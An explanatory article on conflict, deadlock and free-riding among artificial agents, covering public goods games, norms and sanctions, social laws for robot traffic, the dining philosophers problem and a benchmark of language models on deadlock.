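# Individual goals and collective welfare in societies of artificial agents: conflict, deadlock, free-riding and the design of norms

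## Individual goals, group welfare and norms: the basic problem

A multi-agent system is a set of computer programs or robots that act in a shared environment. Each one, called an agent, chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal. Examples include robots that cross the same warehouse floor and programs that trade in the same market. Collective welfare is how well the whole population does. Researchers usually measure it as the sum of what all the agents earn, though some also look at how equal the earnings are or whether the group survives.

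An agent can make its group worse off by pursuing its own goal. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of how systems of many AI agents can fail, gives a low-stakes example. An AI assistant could reserve a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest. This is slightly more convenient for the user, but if every assistant did it, hardly anyone could find a table. This is a social dilemma, in which each agent gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if everyone does so.

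Some multi-agent systems contain no dilemma of this sort. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for writing software in which one agent plans, another carries out the plan and a third reviews the result. The three have different jobs but no goals of their own, since all of them exist to produce the code. A trading agent that maximizes its own profit does have a goal of its own, and it will pursue it whether or not this suits the market as a whole. Agents can be rivals even when their goals are of the same kind, as they are in a market where each agent maximizes its own profit.

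### Conflict, deadlock and free-riding

Agents in a shared environment can fail one another in several ways, and the remedies differ. In a conflict, one agent's action spoils another's plan, as when two robots drive into the same crossing and collide. (*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* uses the word more broadly, so that even an exhausted fishery counts as a conflict.) In a deadlock, each agent waits for something that another holds, so none can proceed. Suppose two programs need the same two files. One locks the first file, the other locks the second, and each waits for the other to release its file. The programs will never finish, even though neither has damaged the other's work. In free-riding, an agent benefits from what others contribute and contributes nothing itself.

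Whether these troubles would vanish if all the agents wanted the same thing depends on what "the same thing" means. Two runners who both want the gold medal have matching wishes, but only one can win. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* uses a stricter sense, in which the agents rank all outcomes identically, like teammates who win or lose together.

Conflict can arise even among agents that agree in this strict sense. The survey includes an experiment in which two language models had to make way for emergency vehicles. One had learned American driving rules and pulled over to the right, while the other had learned Indian rules and pulled over to the left. They failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. The researchers created this clash deliberately, so we can infer little from the figure about how often real vehicles would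 get in each other's way. But the experiment does show that a common goal doesn't determine which of two good methods to use.

Deadlock can also arise among agents with a common goal. Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026), in *DPBench*, trace it to symmetry, since identical agents tend to make the same move at the same moment. Free-riding requires a gap between what is good for the agent and what is good for the group, so it cannot arise among agents whose only goal is the group's total. Such an agent may still misjudge what the group needs, but it has nothing to gain by holding back.

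According to the survey, as AI improves, better communication and better reasoning about others should remove many failures among agents with a common goal. But where interests diverge, greater capability may make the outcome worse, because a more capable agent is also better at getting what it wants at others' expense.

### The public goods game

Economists study free-riding with a simple game about a public good, a benefit that everyone receives whether or not they helped to pay for it. Each of N agents starts with an endowment of tokens and decides how many to put into a common pool. The game multiplies the pool by some factor and divides the result equally among all N agents, including those that put in nothing. An agent's payoff is therefore:

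payoff = endowment − own contribution + (multiplier × total contributions) / N

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran a version of this game with seven language model agents, each given 20 tokens per round, and a multiplier of 1.6. In a simpler version, without the punishments and rewards that their experiment adds, all seven agents share one pool. If everyone contributes everything, the pool holds 140 tokens and grows to 224, so each agent receives 32. If nobody contributes, each agent keeps its 20, so all of them are better off when everyone contributes.

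If one agent keeps its 20 tokens while the other six contribute theirs, the pool of 120 grows to 192 and each of the seven receives about 27.4. With the 20 it kept, the defector has about 47.4. It gains 15.4 tokens by defecting, while the other six lose about 4.6 each and the group as a whole loses 12.

The same 15.4 tokens separate the two choices whatever the others do:

| Other agents that contribute all 20 tokens | Payoff for contributing 20 | Payoff for contributing nothing |
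|---|---|---|
| None | 4.6 | 20.0 |
| Three | 18.3 | 33.7 |
| Six | 32.0 | 47.4 |

Each token contributed to the pool becomes 1.6 tokens, which is split among the seven agents, so the giver gets back 1.6/7, or about 0.23. The other six together receive about 1.37. The giver therefore loses about 0.77 tokens, while the group's total rises by 0.6. The dilemma exists whenever the multiplier lies between 1 and N. Below 1, contributions would shrink in the pool, and there would be no point in making them. Above N, every token would return more than the agent put in, so a purely selfish agent would contribute all it had.

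In a single round, an agent that cares only about its own payoff contributes nothing, and a group of such agents ends up with 20 tokens each. Game theorists call this outcome a Nash equilibrium because no agent can do better by changing its own choice alone. It does not help much if one or two agents contribute anyway. With these numbers, at least five of the seven must contribute in full before the contributors earn more than the 20 tokens they would have had if nobody gave anything.

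Larger groups make the problem worse if the multiplier stays the same. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, used a multiplier of 2, which returns half of each contribution to the giver in a group of four but only about 3 per cent in a group of 64. They had three language models write strategies for this game and two other dilemmas, under instructions to be either selfish or public-spirited. They then simulated 512 users who tended to copy whichever combination of model and instruction earned more. In the larger groups, this copying moved the population towards selfish strategies and low welfare, without any agent having to turn selfish. Willis and colleagues present the result as an illustration of where imitation pushes a population, not as a forecast, and real users may well choose their assistants for reasons other than payoff.

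### Giving and holding back

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* distinguishes free-riding in cases where people must contribute resources from free-riding in cases where they must restrain themselves, as when many polluters each have to emit less. The cases of restraint often involve a common-pool resource, a shared stock from which what one agent takes is lost to the others. A fishery is the standard example. It is hard to exclude anyone from either a common-pool resource or a public good, but one agent's use of a public good, such as a radio broadcast, leaves no less for the others.

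With a stock, what agents take in one round also affects how much is available in later rounds, which is not the case in the simple public goods game. In the version that Willis and colleagues use, four agents share a stock that starts at its maximum of 16 units. In each round, a restrained agent takes an eighth of the current stock and a greedy one takes a quarter. If all four are restrained, 8 units remain and grow back to 16 by the next round, so each agent can take 2 units in each of the game's 20 rounds, or 40 in all. If all four are greedy, each takes 4 units in the first round and nothing afterwards, because an empty stock cannot regrow.

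One greedy agent among three restrained ones gradually shrinks the stock without emptying it. After the first round the stock recovers only to 13.5 units, and by the twentieth it is less than half its original size. Under these rules the greedy agent ends with about 46 units and each of the others with about 23. The greedy agent therefore still benefits from its greed over the whole game, even though the damage to the stock affects it too. The group's total falls from 160 units to about 115.

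Software agents already draw on stocks of this kind. Willis and colleagues describe a data service that slows down for everyone when too many requests arrive at once. Each user's assistant can either send as many requests as possible or hold back to keep the service fast, and the assistants cannot discuss this choice with one another. They also mention programs that collect training data for language models, which have unintentionally taken down some small code-hosting sites by sending them too many requests.

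### Norms, obligations and sanctions

Human groups deal with such problems partly through norms, and designers of artificial agents have borrowed the idea. A norm is a shared standard for what agents in a society should or should not do. Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen (2006), in *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems*, describe norms as soft constraints, meaning that agents can break them and the system must have a way to handle violations.

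An obligation is a norm that requires a given agent to do something under stated conditions, and a sanction is a penalty or reward for violating or meeting a norm. A program can use an obligation only if it is stated exactly. In *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions*, Yan, Nardin and colleagues (2024) write obligations in a small programming language that specifies which agent must act, what it must bring about, the deadline, and the condition under which the duty stays in force. In one of their examples, an agent named Alice has three seconds to bring about a certain state. If she fails and is not in an emergency, she incurs a fine. An agent named Bob then has two seconds to collect it or be removed from the system. Obliging Bob to collect the fine makes sense because punishing takes effort and an agent may prefer to leave it to others, a problem known as second-order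 free-riding.

Some norms hold without sanctions. Villatoro, Sen and Sabater-Mir, in *Of Social Norms and Sanctioning*, distinguish norms that select one of several equally good solutions from norms that require agents to act against their own interest. The classic example of the first kind, a coordination norm, is which side of the road people drive on. Left and right work equally well as long as everyone makes the same choice, and once others drive on the left, a driver has every reason to do so too. Sanctions may still help such a norm spread faster.

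A norm that requires each agent to contribute its 20 tokens is different, because a defector still gains 15.4 tokens when everyone else obeys. Villatoro and colleagues conclude that norms of this kind need outside rewards or punishments before a society will accept them. That may be too strong as a general claim about people, who sometimes keep to a norm out of guilt or habit. But for an agent that only maximizes its own payoff, it follows from the arithmetic, at least in a single round.

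A system can uphold a norm through regimentation or enforcement. Regimentation makes the forbidden act impossible, while enforcement leaves it possible but detects and sanctions it. King (2016), in *Governing Governance*, a doctoral thesis on the design of institutions, explains the difference with a railway. A station can regiment the rule that passengers need a ticket by installing a barrier that opens only for ticket holders, or enforce it by leaving the platform open and fining those who travel without paying. Enforcement may need a further rule that allows a guard to remove from the train any passenger who refuses to pay the fine.

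Barriers have the advantage of not depending on anyone's willingness to obey, but they cannot always be built. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (2015), a paper on how to detect violations that a monitor cannot directly see, notes that it is often difficult or impossible to regiment every action. Barriers also make no exceptions. King gives the example of a driver who has good reason to break the speed limit in an emergency but would be held back by a car with a built-in limit.

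Enforcement works only as well as detection does. In the public goods game above, a fine of 15.5 tokens would be enough to make full defection unprofitable if the system caught every defector. If it caught one in four, the fine would have to exceed 61 tokens, three times what an agent owns at the start of a round. An agent that can decide whether to comply may weigh the fine against the chance of being caught.

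### Why not program every agent to behave?

A programmer who wants robots to keep left can write that rule into each of them, which works if one designer builds all the agents and nobody else can add any. In an open system, agents come from many different programmers and the population changes over time, so, as King points out, no one is in a position to reprogram them all. *Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2016) adds that an agent may leave and come back under another identity. The threat of expulsion or a bad reputation does little to deter such an agent.

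The owners' interests matter as much as the technical obstacles. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026), a research agenda on agents that help to run buildings, observes that the parties in a building have partly conflicting interests and that artificial agents increasingly represent each party. A landlord's agent and a tenant's agent may each do exactly what its owner asks and still conflict over the heating. Making every agent faithful to its owner does not remove a dilemma between the owners, and may make it worse.

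How much a designer can settle in advance depends on how closed the system is. Davidsson and Johansson, as reported by Boella and colleagues, concluded that the designer of the environment can largely control how far agents follow norms in a closed society, while a more open society has to rely on the people who build and own the agents. A fleet of robots owned by one company is about as closed as a society can be, so its designer can write the rules beforehand and count on every robot to obey.

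## Traffic laws for robots sharing a grid

Even when one company owns all the robots in a warehouse, someone has to decide what rules they follow. In *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995) looked for traffic rules that would keep robots from colliding without slowing them down too much. They call such rules a social law, a set of restrictions that the designer fixes in advance and that binds every agent.

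One of Shoham and Tennenholtz's examples is Gofer, a project to put about 100 mobile robots in a building at Stanford University, with members of the department programming them individually. A single programmer writing all the programs would need to foresee every way in which the robots might interfere with one another. The opposite approach is to let everyone program freely and have the robots negotiate, or appeal to a central controller, whenever they get in each other's way. Shoham and Tennenholtz do not object to negotiation itself, but with many robots there might be something to negotiate at every step, and a controller might be overwhelmed by requests. If all robots keep to the right of a path, however, they avoid head-on collisions without communicating.

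### The grid and Traffic Law 1

A group of m robots moves on an n-by-n grid, where m is less than n. The grid could represent the aisles of a warehouse. At each step, a robot moves to a neighbouring cell or stays put, and two robots collide if they are in the same cell. Each robot receives target cells at random times and tries to reach them using as little time or energy as possible.

A move normally takes one unit of time and one of energy. The first move after a stop takes c units of each, where c is greater than 1. Standing still uses time but no energy. No robot benefits from another's delay, but one robot's best route may run through a cell that another is about to enter.

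Traffic Law 1 is for robots that cannot sense one another. All of them must keep moving along the same closed loop, which passes through every cell once. The loop runs back and forth across the rows from the top of the grid to the bottom, then returns up the rightmost column. Every robot advances one cell per step, so the gaps between them never change, and robots that start in different cells never collide.

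A robot on this loop reaches any target within n² steps, which is 10,000 steps when n = 100. If the target is the cell just behind the robot, the trip takes 9,999 steps, although on an empty grid the robot could turn round. The law also fixes every move, so the robots have nothing left to plan.

### Traffic Law 2

Shoham and Tennenholtz's second law requires robots that can detect others in adjacent cells, including diagonal ones. It also requires a fairly empty grid, in which the number of robots, m, grows no faster than the square root of n. For example, a grid with n = 100 might have m = 10.

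The designer divides the grid into blocks of 2m × 2m cells, where m is the number of robots. With ten robots, a 100 × 100 grid has 25 blocks of 20 × 20. The lines of this coarser grid serve as one-way roads, with alternate rows running right and left and alternate columns running down and up. At a junction, the robot that arrived first goes first, and if two arrive together, the one travelling along a column has priority. A robot may turn between rows and columns at most k times, where k is a small constant, before it enters the block that contains its target.

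Inside the block, the robot drives along the lowest inner row towards its right-hand end. When it gets there, or finds another robot directly in front, it stops and waits for 2n + ckm time units. From the right-hand end it then travels to a fixed exit point in 4m − 2 steps, along a path that passes through its target. Since 4m − 2 is the shortest possible distance, every step brings the robot one cell closer to the exit point. Two robots that set out at different times are therefore always at different distances from that point, so they can never be in the same cell.

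The long wait gives other robots time to finish, which saves energy on restarts. The robot can switch off its engine in the meantime. Shoham and Tennenholtz prove that no collisions occur and that a trip which would take t steps on an empty grid takes at most t + 2n + o(n) time units, where o(n) becomes negligible compared with n as the grid grows. The energy used is close to t for trips long compared with the number of robots.

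| Trip on a 100 × 100 grid | Steps on an empty grid | Traffic Law 1, worst case | Traffic Law 2, bound without the remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| To a neighbouring cell | 1 | 9,999 | 201 |
| To a cell 100 steps away | 100 | 9,900 | 300 |
| From corner to opposite corner | 198 | 9,802 | 398 |

On a grid of this size, the remainder is not small. If c = 2 and k = 4, the ckm part of the wait alone is 80 time units, compared with 200 for 2n. On a grid with 10,000 rows and 100 robots, it is 800, compared with 20,000. The theorem is about large grids, and the paper presents the robots mainly as a demonstration of the approach.

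If robots can restart easily, the designer can drop the long wait, and a trip of t steps then takes about ct time units. With c = 1.5, a trip of 100 steps takes about 150 time units. Shoham and Tennenholtz conclude that building robots that accelerate easily may be more important than giving them a sophisticated way of communicating.

For denser traffic, with almost as many robots as rows, they apply the rule for a single block to the whole grid. Each robot then makes laps of about 4n steps, or 400 in our example, needs no sensors and never has to stop. But a robot with several targets may not pass over all of them in one lap. Traffic Law 2 gives a robot more freedom to plan the order of its visits and its route between them.

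### What makes a law useful

In the second half of their paper, Shoham and Tennenholtz move from robots to agents in general. They define a social law as a set of pairs, each with an action and a condition. The law forbids the action in every state where the condition is true. For example, a law could pair the action "enter the junction" with the condition "another robot reached it first."

The law also affects the possible results of the actions it still permits. Without traffic rules, a car that turns left may end up in the side street or in a collision. If everyone obeys suitable rules, the car can only end up in the side street. A stricter law can therefore make the results of an action more predictable, but it leaves agents fewer actions to choose from. For example, a ban on all movement would prevent every collision but would also keep robots from reaching their destinations.

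To find the right balance, the designer picks a set of focal states, the situations that agents may need to reach or start from. For a robot, these could be all the cells that might become targets. A law is useful if an agent in any focal state has a legal plan that is guaranteed to reach any other focal state, as long as the other agents also obey the law.

Finding a useful law is NP-complete. This means a computer can check a proposed law quickly, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case. The proof starts from 3-SAT, a puzzle known to be hard. The puzzle is to assign true or false to each variable in a list of clauses, such as "x or y or not-z", so that every clause has at least one true part. With 40 variables, there are about a trillion ways to do this assignment, whether or not it solves the puzzle.

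Shoham and Tennenholtz turn each puzzle into an agent that must pass through a row of states, one for each clause. To get past the clause "x or y or not-z", the agent must perform one of three actions, named x, y and not-z. Each action works only if the law forbids its opposite, so x and not-x can never both work. The focal states are the beginning and end of the row, so a useful law must leave a working action at every clause. If we count the working actions as true, a useful law gives us a solution to the puzzle, and any solution gives us a useful law. A fast way to find useful laws would therefore also be a fast way to solve 3-SAT.

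The difficulty of finding a law matters less than it would for a task that robots repeat all day, since the designer needs to find the law only once. Shoham and Tennenholtz also describe conditions under which the time needed grows only polynomially with the number of states. In one set of conditions, few actions and rules apply to any one state, the number of focal states stays below a fixed limit, and the plans between focal states are short and always pass through the same states. Without the limit on focal states, or without either requirement on the plans, the problem is NP-complete again. The problem is also tractable if an agent consists of a few separate components, such as position and arm angle, and only a few laws affect each one.

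Later researchers have allowed richer conditions in the laws. *Synthesizing Social Laws with ATL Conditions* (Galimullin and Kuijer, 2024) uses conditions written in ATL, a logic for describing what groups of agents can bring about. The problem remains NP-complete.

### Choosing and testing a law

Often several laws would work. *Minimal Social Laws* proposes choosing the useful law with the fewest constraints, because it leaves the agents the most flexibility.

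*A Graph-Theoretical Perspective on Law Design for Multiagent Systems* (Shi and Naumov, 2025) illustrates the idea with three factories that must each dump waste into a river once every three days. The fish die if all three dump on the same day. A law that assigns each factory its own day needs six bans, two per factory. But three bans are enough if a different factory is banned from dumping each day. Removing any one of these three bans would let all the factories legally dump on the same day.

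Shi and Naumov also consider a weaker kind of law, under which a disaster can still happen but someone is always responsible for it. In their example, a single ban on factory A dumping on the first day is enough. If the fish die on that day, A has broken the law. If they die on another day, B and C are both responsible, since either could have dumped safely on the first day. This leaves the factories more room to agree on a schedule among themselves. Finding the smallest law of either kind is NP-hard, even when each agent acts only once, but known approximation algorithms can efficiently find laws reasonably close to the smallest.

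Plausible laws can also fail in ways the designer didn't foresee. In *Automated Verification of Social Law Robustness in STRIPS*, Karpas, Shleyfman and Tennenholtz look for such failures with a planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading to a goal. They give each agent its own copy of the world, plus one copy that all the agents share. The planner looks for individual plans that succeed in the private copies but lead to a collision or deadlock when the agents carry them out together. If no such plans exist, the law is robust for agents that obey it and pursue their own goals.

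One test case was a crossroads where cars arrive from four sides and all want to go straight ahead. With no law, the planner found a crash. The designer then told cars to wait until the space in front of them was clear, and the planner found a deadlock, with cars blocking one another in the middle of the junction. A rule to give way to the right led to another deadlock, with four cars each waiting for the next. The law that finally passed the test required only cars from the north and south to give way, and kept cars out of a blocked junction. It prevents circular waiting by treating the directions differently, much as programs can avoid deadlock by taking shared resources in a fixed order.

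Each check of the crossroads took a fraction of a second. On 66 standard planning problems, the planner finished 63 within the five-minute limit. But these problems probably did not contain robust laws, so the figures mostly measure how quickly a planner can find a flaw. Proving that a law has no flaws may take longer.

The planner assumes that every action has the expected effect, but real robots sometimes slip. Fernandez, Probine and colleagues (2026), in *Social Laws for Multi-agent Coordination in Stochastic Environments*, extend the theory to actions with uncertain outcomes. They calculate the reward E that an agent could expect if it were the only one acting, then the lowest reward it could expect when every agent follows a plan that would be best if that agent were acting alone. If the lowest expected reward is at least a fraction α of E, they call the system α-robust for that agent.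 The designer can then compare laws by the product α × E.

A speed limit of 10 miles per hour for self-driving cars might give an α close to 1, because the cars would rarely interfere with one another, but E would be low because every trip would be slow. Fernandez and colleagues tested a similar rule on small grids. The penalty was 1 for a fast move, 2 for a slow move and 100 for a collision, and fast moves sometimes took an agent to the wrong cell. When two agents drove in opposite directions in neighbouring lanes and 20 or 40 per cent of fast moves went wrong, a law requiring slow moves brought a net benefit. When the agents swapped corners and were allowed to move only clockwise, the slow law helped on short grids but did more harm than good on long ones.

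### Why would a robot obey?

These calculations hold only if agents obey the law. Shoham and Tennenholtz state this assumption and leave open how much damage rogue agents could do. Fernandez and colleagues make the same assumption three decades later.

The assumption that every robot will obey is a strong one even for Traffic Law 1. Suppose ten robots circulate on the 100 × 100 grid, and one of them has a target directly above it, in the row it has just left. It needs more than 9,800 steps to get there if it obeys the law, but only one if it breaks the law and moves straight up. With the other nine scattered at random, the chance of hitting one of them is about 1 in 1,100. A robot that weighs the time saved against this risk may well take the short cut. But a collision also harms the other robot, and if all ten take short cuts regularly, none of them can count on a safe trip.

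One response is to look for laws that agents have no reason to break. In *On stable social laws and qualitative equilibria*, Tennenholtz (1998) assumes cautious agents that judge each action by its worst possible result. He calls a law stable if no agent can guarantee itself a higher payoff by breaking it while the other agent obeys, and if all permitted actions give an agent the same payoff.

In one of his games, two agents each choose among four actions, A, B, C and D. If each chooses A or B, both receive 1. The table gives the second agent's payoffs.

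| Second agent's action | If the first agent plays A | If the first agent plays B |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 2 |
| D | 2 | 0 |

Suppose the designer tells both agents to play A. The second agent knows what the first will do, and can earn 2 by switching to D. If the designer tells the first agent to play B instead, the second can switch to C. But suppose the law merely forbids C and D. The second agent no longer knows whether it will face A or B, so either forbidden action might earn it nothing, while obeying guarantees 1. The same holds for the first agent. The law is stable because it leaves both agents some choice.

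This works only if the agents are as cautious as Tennenholtz assumes. If the second agent believes that the first plays A 70 per cent of the time, it expects to earn 1.4 on average from D, and will break the law if it maximizes its average payoff. A robot that plans only for the worst case will not take the short cut across the grid, but one that plans for the average probably will. Tennenholtz defends his assumption with the example of agents that have contracted to deliver a certain result to a client, and so care about what they can guarantee. This seems reasonable for some commercial systems, but not all.

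Some games have no stable law, and deciding whether a game has one that guarantees a given payoff is again NP-complete. Stable laws also do not solve free-riding. In the public goods game of the previous section, contributing nothing always earns an agent more, so even the most cautious agent will break a law that requires it to contribute, and the only stable law requires everyone to keep their tokens.

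Fernandez and colleagues mention earlier work on k-robustness, which measures whether a set of norms still works when a certain number of agents break them. Traffic Law 1 does badly by this measure because a single robot that leaves the loop can cause a collision.

A designer can also pay self-interested agents to accept restrictions on their actions, as in *A Truthful Multiunit Profit-Optimal Mechanism for Synthesizing Social Laws* (Wu, Huang and Wang, 2026). In the paper's example, two agents share a data store and must not both write to it at once. Each forbidden action costs the first agent 10 and the second 15. The designer assigns a value to each desirable property, such as 30 for never having a write conflict, and subtracts the cost of the restrictions.

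| Law | Value | Cost | Value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 32 | 0 | 32 |
| Neither agent may write while the other has control | 90 | 25 | 65 |
| In addition, the second agent must write when it has control | 98 | 40 | 58 |
| In addition, both agents must write when they have control | 106 | 50 | 56 |

The last law achieves the most, but the second is the best buy, because the further restrictions cost more than they are worth.

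But the designer doesn't know the agents' true costs, and an agent may exaggerate its own to get more money. Wu and colleagues therefore design an auction. For each action it gives up, an agent receives the highest price it could have asked without losing that sale. Its own bid affects whether it sells but not the price it gets, so it gains nothing by lying. No agent that bids honestly can expect to lose by taking part. Finding the best law is at least as hard as 3-SAT, so Wu and colleagues translate the task into a form that standard optimization software can handle.

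Payment gives an agent a reason to accept the law, but not necessarily to obey it afterwards. The model assumes that forbidden actions become impossible once the law is in force, but a real agent might take the money and write to the store anyway. The designer would then have to block the agent's access to the store, or detect the violation and impose a sanction.

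## Deadlock over exclusive resources: dining philosophers and coding agents

A lock can keep two agents from writing to the same data store at once, because the second has to wait until the first unlocks it. But locks can cause a deadlock when agents need two or more resources at the same time, as when two programs each lock one file and wait for the file the other has locked.

Dijkstra (1971), in *Hierarchical Ordering of Sequential Processes*, illustrates the problem with five philosophers who alternate between thinking and eating. They sit at a round table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs two forks to eat spaghetti. The philosophers represent programs, and the forks represent anything that only one program can use at a time, such as a printer. With five forks, at most two philosophers can eat at once.

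### How the philosophers get stuck

Dijkstra first considers a simple program that every philosopher follows:

1. Think until hungry.
2. Wait until the left fork is free, then take it.
3. Wait until the right fork is free, then take it.
4. Eat.
5. Put both forks back and start again.

This program prevents conflicts, since two neighbours can never eat at the same time. But if all five become hungry together, and each takes the left fork, no forks are left on the table. Each then waits for the right fork, which a neighbour is holding and will not put back before eating, so all five wait forever.

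If even one philosopher is late, the others avoid deadlock, because a neighbour can pick up the latecomer's fork, eat, and put both forks back. The program may therefore run for a long time before it deadlocks, and a brief test may miss the problem.

A more sophisticated rule does not help if the philosophers remain identical. If all five start in the same situation, act at the same moments and follow the same deterministic rule, they will still be in the same situation as one another after every step. One of them could hold two forks only if all five did, which would take ten forks, so nobody ever eats. For example, if they all put the left fork back after waiting a minute and try again a minute later, they will pick up their left forks together again. To avoid this, the philosophers must differ in some way, for instance by taking turns or making random choices.

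### Four conditions and their remedies

Coffman, Elphick and Shoshani (1971), in *System Deadlocks*, list four conditions that must all hold for a deadlock to occur:

- Exclusive use: only one agent at a time can use a resource.
- Holding while waiting: agents keep what they have while they wait for more.
- No forced release: nobody can take a resource from an agent that has not finished with it.
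- Circular wait: the agents form a closed chain, in which each waits for something that the next one holds.

A designer can prevent deadlock by removing any one of these four conditions. The usual remedies remove one of the three other than exclusive use, which is often necessary: two programs can safely read the same file at the same time, but they can't safely update it at the same time.

| Remedy | What happens at the table | Condition removed |
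|---|---|---|
| Fixed order of resources | Everyone takes the lower-numbered fork first | Circular wait |
| One agent acts differently | Four philosophers take the left fork first, the fifth takes the right | Circular wait |
| Timeout | A philosopher who has waited too long has to put the fork down | No forced release |
| Arbiter | A waiter gives a philosopher both forks or none | Holding while waiting |

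Deadlock cannot occur if the forks are numbered and every philosopher takes them in rising order. A deadlock would require some philosophers to be waiting in a circle. The first would hold fork a and wait for fork b, the second would hold b and wait for c, and so on until the last, who would hold z and wait for a. Each would be waiting for a higher-numbered fork than the one in hand, so a < b < c < … < z < a. This is impossible, because no number is smaller than itself. The same argument works for any number of agents and resources.

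At a round table, the rule that everyone picks up the lower-numbered fork first makes one philosopher reach for the forks in the opposite order from the rest. If the forks are numbered 1 to 5 around the table, four philosophers have the lower-numbered fork on their left and start with that one. The fifth sits between fork 5 on the left and fork 1 on the right, and so has to start with the one on the right.

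Timeouts are less reliable. Philosophers who all wait for exactly the same time will put their forks down together and get stuck again, so the waiting times should vary. A timeout can also interrupt a philosopher whose neighbour is only eating slowly. Coffman and colleagues describe a more exact method, in which the system records what each task holds and what it is waiting for. If there is only one resource of each kind, a deadlock exists exactly when this record contains a loop. The system can then stop whichever tasks it can interrupt with the least disruption, although a task stopped halfway through updating a file may lose its work.

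Dijkstra's own solution comes close to an arbiter. A shared list records whether each philosopher is thinking, hungry or eating. A hungry philosopher may eat only if neither neighbour is eating, and otherwise goes to sleep, so nobody ever holds just one fork. A philosopher who finishes eating wakes any hungry neighbour who can now start. Later in the paper, Dijkstra suggests handing the list to a separate process, a "secretary", which decides when each philosopher may proceed.

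An arbiter of this kind has to know everything an agent will need before the agent starts. Coffman and colleagues point out that requesting everything at once may also leave resources idle for long periods. A fixed order avoids some of this waste. OS/360, an IBM operating system of the 1960s, used one to allocate storage, devices and data to each step of a job. But running programs could also request resources by other means, so a circular wait was still possible.

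All four remedies, like the traffic laws for robots, are rules that a designer fixes in advance and that depend on agents obeying them. If the one philosopher who is supposed to start with the right fork starts with the left instead, all five can get stuck again.

### Starvation

Even if the philosophers never deadlock, one of them may never eat. Computer scientists call this starvation. Unlike in a deadlock, the other agents carry on while one waits indefinitely.

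Dijkstra admits that his solution allows starvation. Suppose philosopher 2 is hungry and sits between philosophers 1 and 3. Philosopher 1 is eating, and philosopher 3 starts before 1 has finished. Philosopher 1 then stops and starts again before 3 has finished. If they continue this way, at least one of them is always eating, so philosopher 2 never gets a turn. Dijkstra suggests adding a "very hungry" state and more complicated rules.

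Some philosophers can starve without reducing the total number of meals. Philosophers 1 and 3 can keep two pairs of forks in use nearly all the time, which is the most the table allows. A designer who measured collective welfare only by total meals would therefore miss the problem.

Requiring philosophers to pick up forks in a fixed order prevents a circular wait if they put their forks back, but it gives them no reason to do so. A selfish philosopher can pick up two forks in the correct order and keep them, which lets that philosopher eat at any time while both neighbours starve.

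### Language models at the table

Hasan and BusiReddyGari's DPBench tests language models on the dining philosophers problem. At each of up to 30 time steps, an agent can grab the left fork, grab the right fork, release what it holds, or wait. If two agents grab the same fork, the one with the lower number gets it. An agent that holds two forks eats automatically and returns both. In most tests, five copies of the same model act simultaneously and cannot send messages.

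The instructions gave the agents no reason to compete. Each agent's instructions were to avoid deadlock, to "maximize total meals eaten by the group" and to ensure that everyone got a fair share. The table shows the results, along with those of a player that chose its moves at random.

| Player | Episodes | Deadlock | 95% interval | Meals per step, whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 30 | 13.3% | 5–30% | 0.30 |
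| GPT-5.2 | 20 | 25% | 11–47% | 0.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20 | 55% | 34–74% | 0.46 |
| Grok 4.1 | 20 | 70% | 48–86% | 0.44 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30 | 76.7% | 59–88% | 0.27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 90% | 74–97% | 0.15 |

Random play avoids deadlock well because five random players seldom all make the same move. But GPT-5.2, Claude and Grok each produced about 50% more meals than random play, even though they deadlocked more often.

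With only 20 or 30 episodes per model, the intervals are wide, and GPT-5.2's interval overlaps with that of random play. Most of the differences between neighbouring models in the table could be due to chance, but the gap between GPT-5.2 and Gemini is too large for that.

The definition of deadlock is also strict. An episode counts as deadlocked as soon as the agents hold all the forks and nobody has two, even though an agent could still release one at the next step. The figures therefore measure how often the agents got into a circular wait, not whether they could have got out of it.

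### What got Gemini unstuck

Hasan and BusiReddyGari then varied the conditions for a single model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had the most room for improvement.

| Condition | Episodes | Deadlock | Meals per step | Evenness of sharing (1 = equal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 30 | 90% | 0.15 | 0.83 |
| One round of messages before each move | 30 | 86.7% | 0.14 | 0.88 |
| Three rounds of messages | 20 | 0% | 0.56 | 0.69 |
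| Five rounds of messages | 20 | 5% | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Advice to predict the neighbours' moves | 20 | 5% | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Advice to wait sometimes before grabbing | 20 | 0% | 0.28 | 0.51 |
| Ordering rule | 20 | 0% | 0.73 | 0.41 |

One round of messages made no detectable difference. A likely reason is that agents could announce their plans but not settle who should change them. If all five announce that they will take the left fork, each learns of the problem, but all five may then change their plans in the same way. Three rounds gave them time to agree on different moves, and they did what they had announced about 76 per cent of the time. Using three rounds takes four to five times as many calls to the model.

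The ordering rule, which adds no overhead, was that even-numbered agents take the right fork first and odd-numbered agents take the left fork first. This is equivalent to a fixed order of the forks, so we already know it prevents a circular wait if every agent follows it. The experiment tested whether the model would follow the rule. The model apparently followed it exactly, since all 20 episodes produced the same number of meals.

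The ordering rule also led to the least equal sharing, probably because of how the game settles ties. Under this rule, neighbours often reach for the same fork first, and the agent with the lower number always gets it, so the other can lose every time. The rule removed deadlock and produced the most meals, but it probably came close to starving some agents.

Perfectly equal sharing can be worse still. When Hasan and BusiReddyGari removed the goals from the instructions and gave only the rules of the game, Gemini deadlocked in every episode and nobody ate, so the score for evenness was a perfect 1.

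Larger groups deadlocked less often. With ten agents, Gemini's deadlock rate fell to 10 per cent and Llama's to about 17 per cent, because deadlock requires all ten to hold one fork each at the same moment. Giving Gemini a memory of the last three or five steps did not help.

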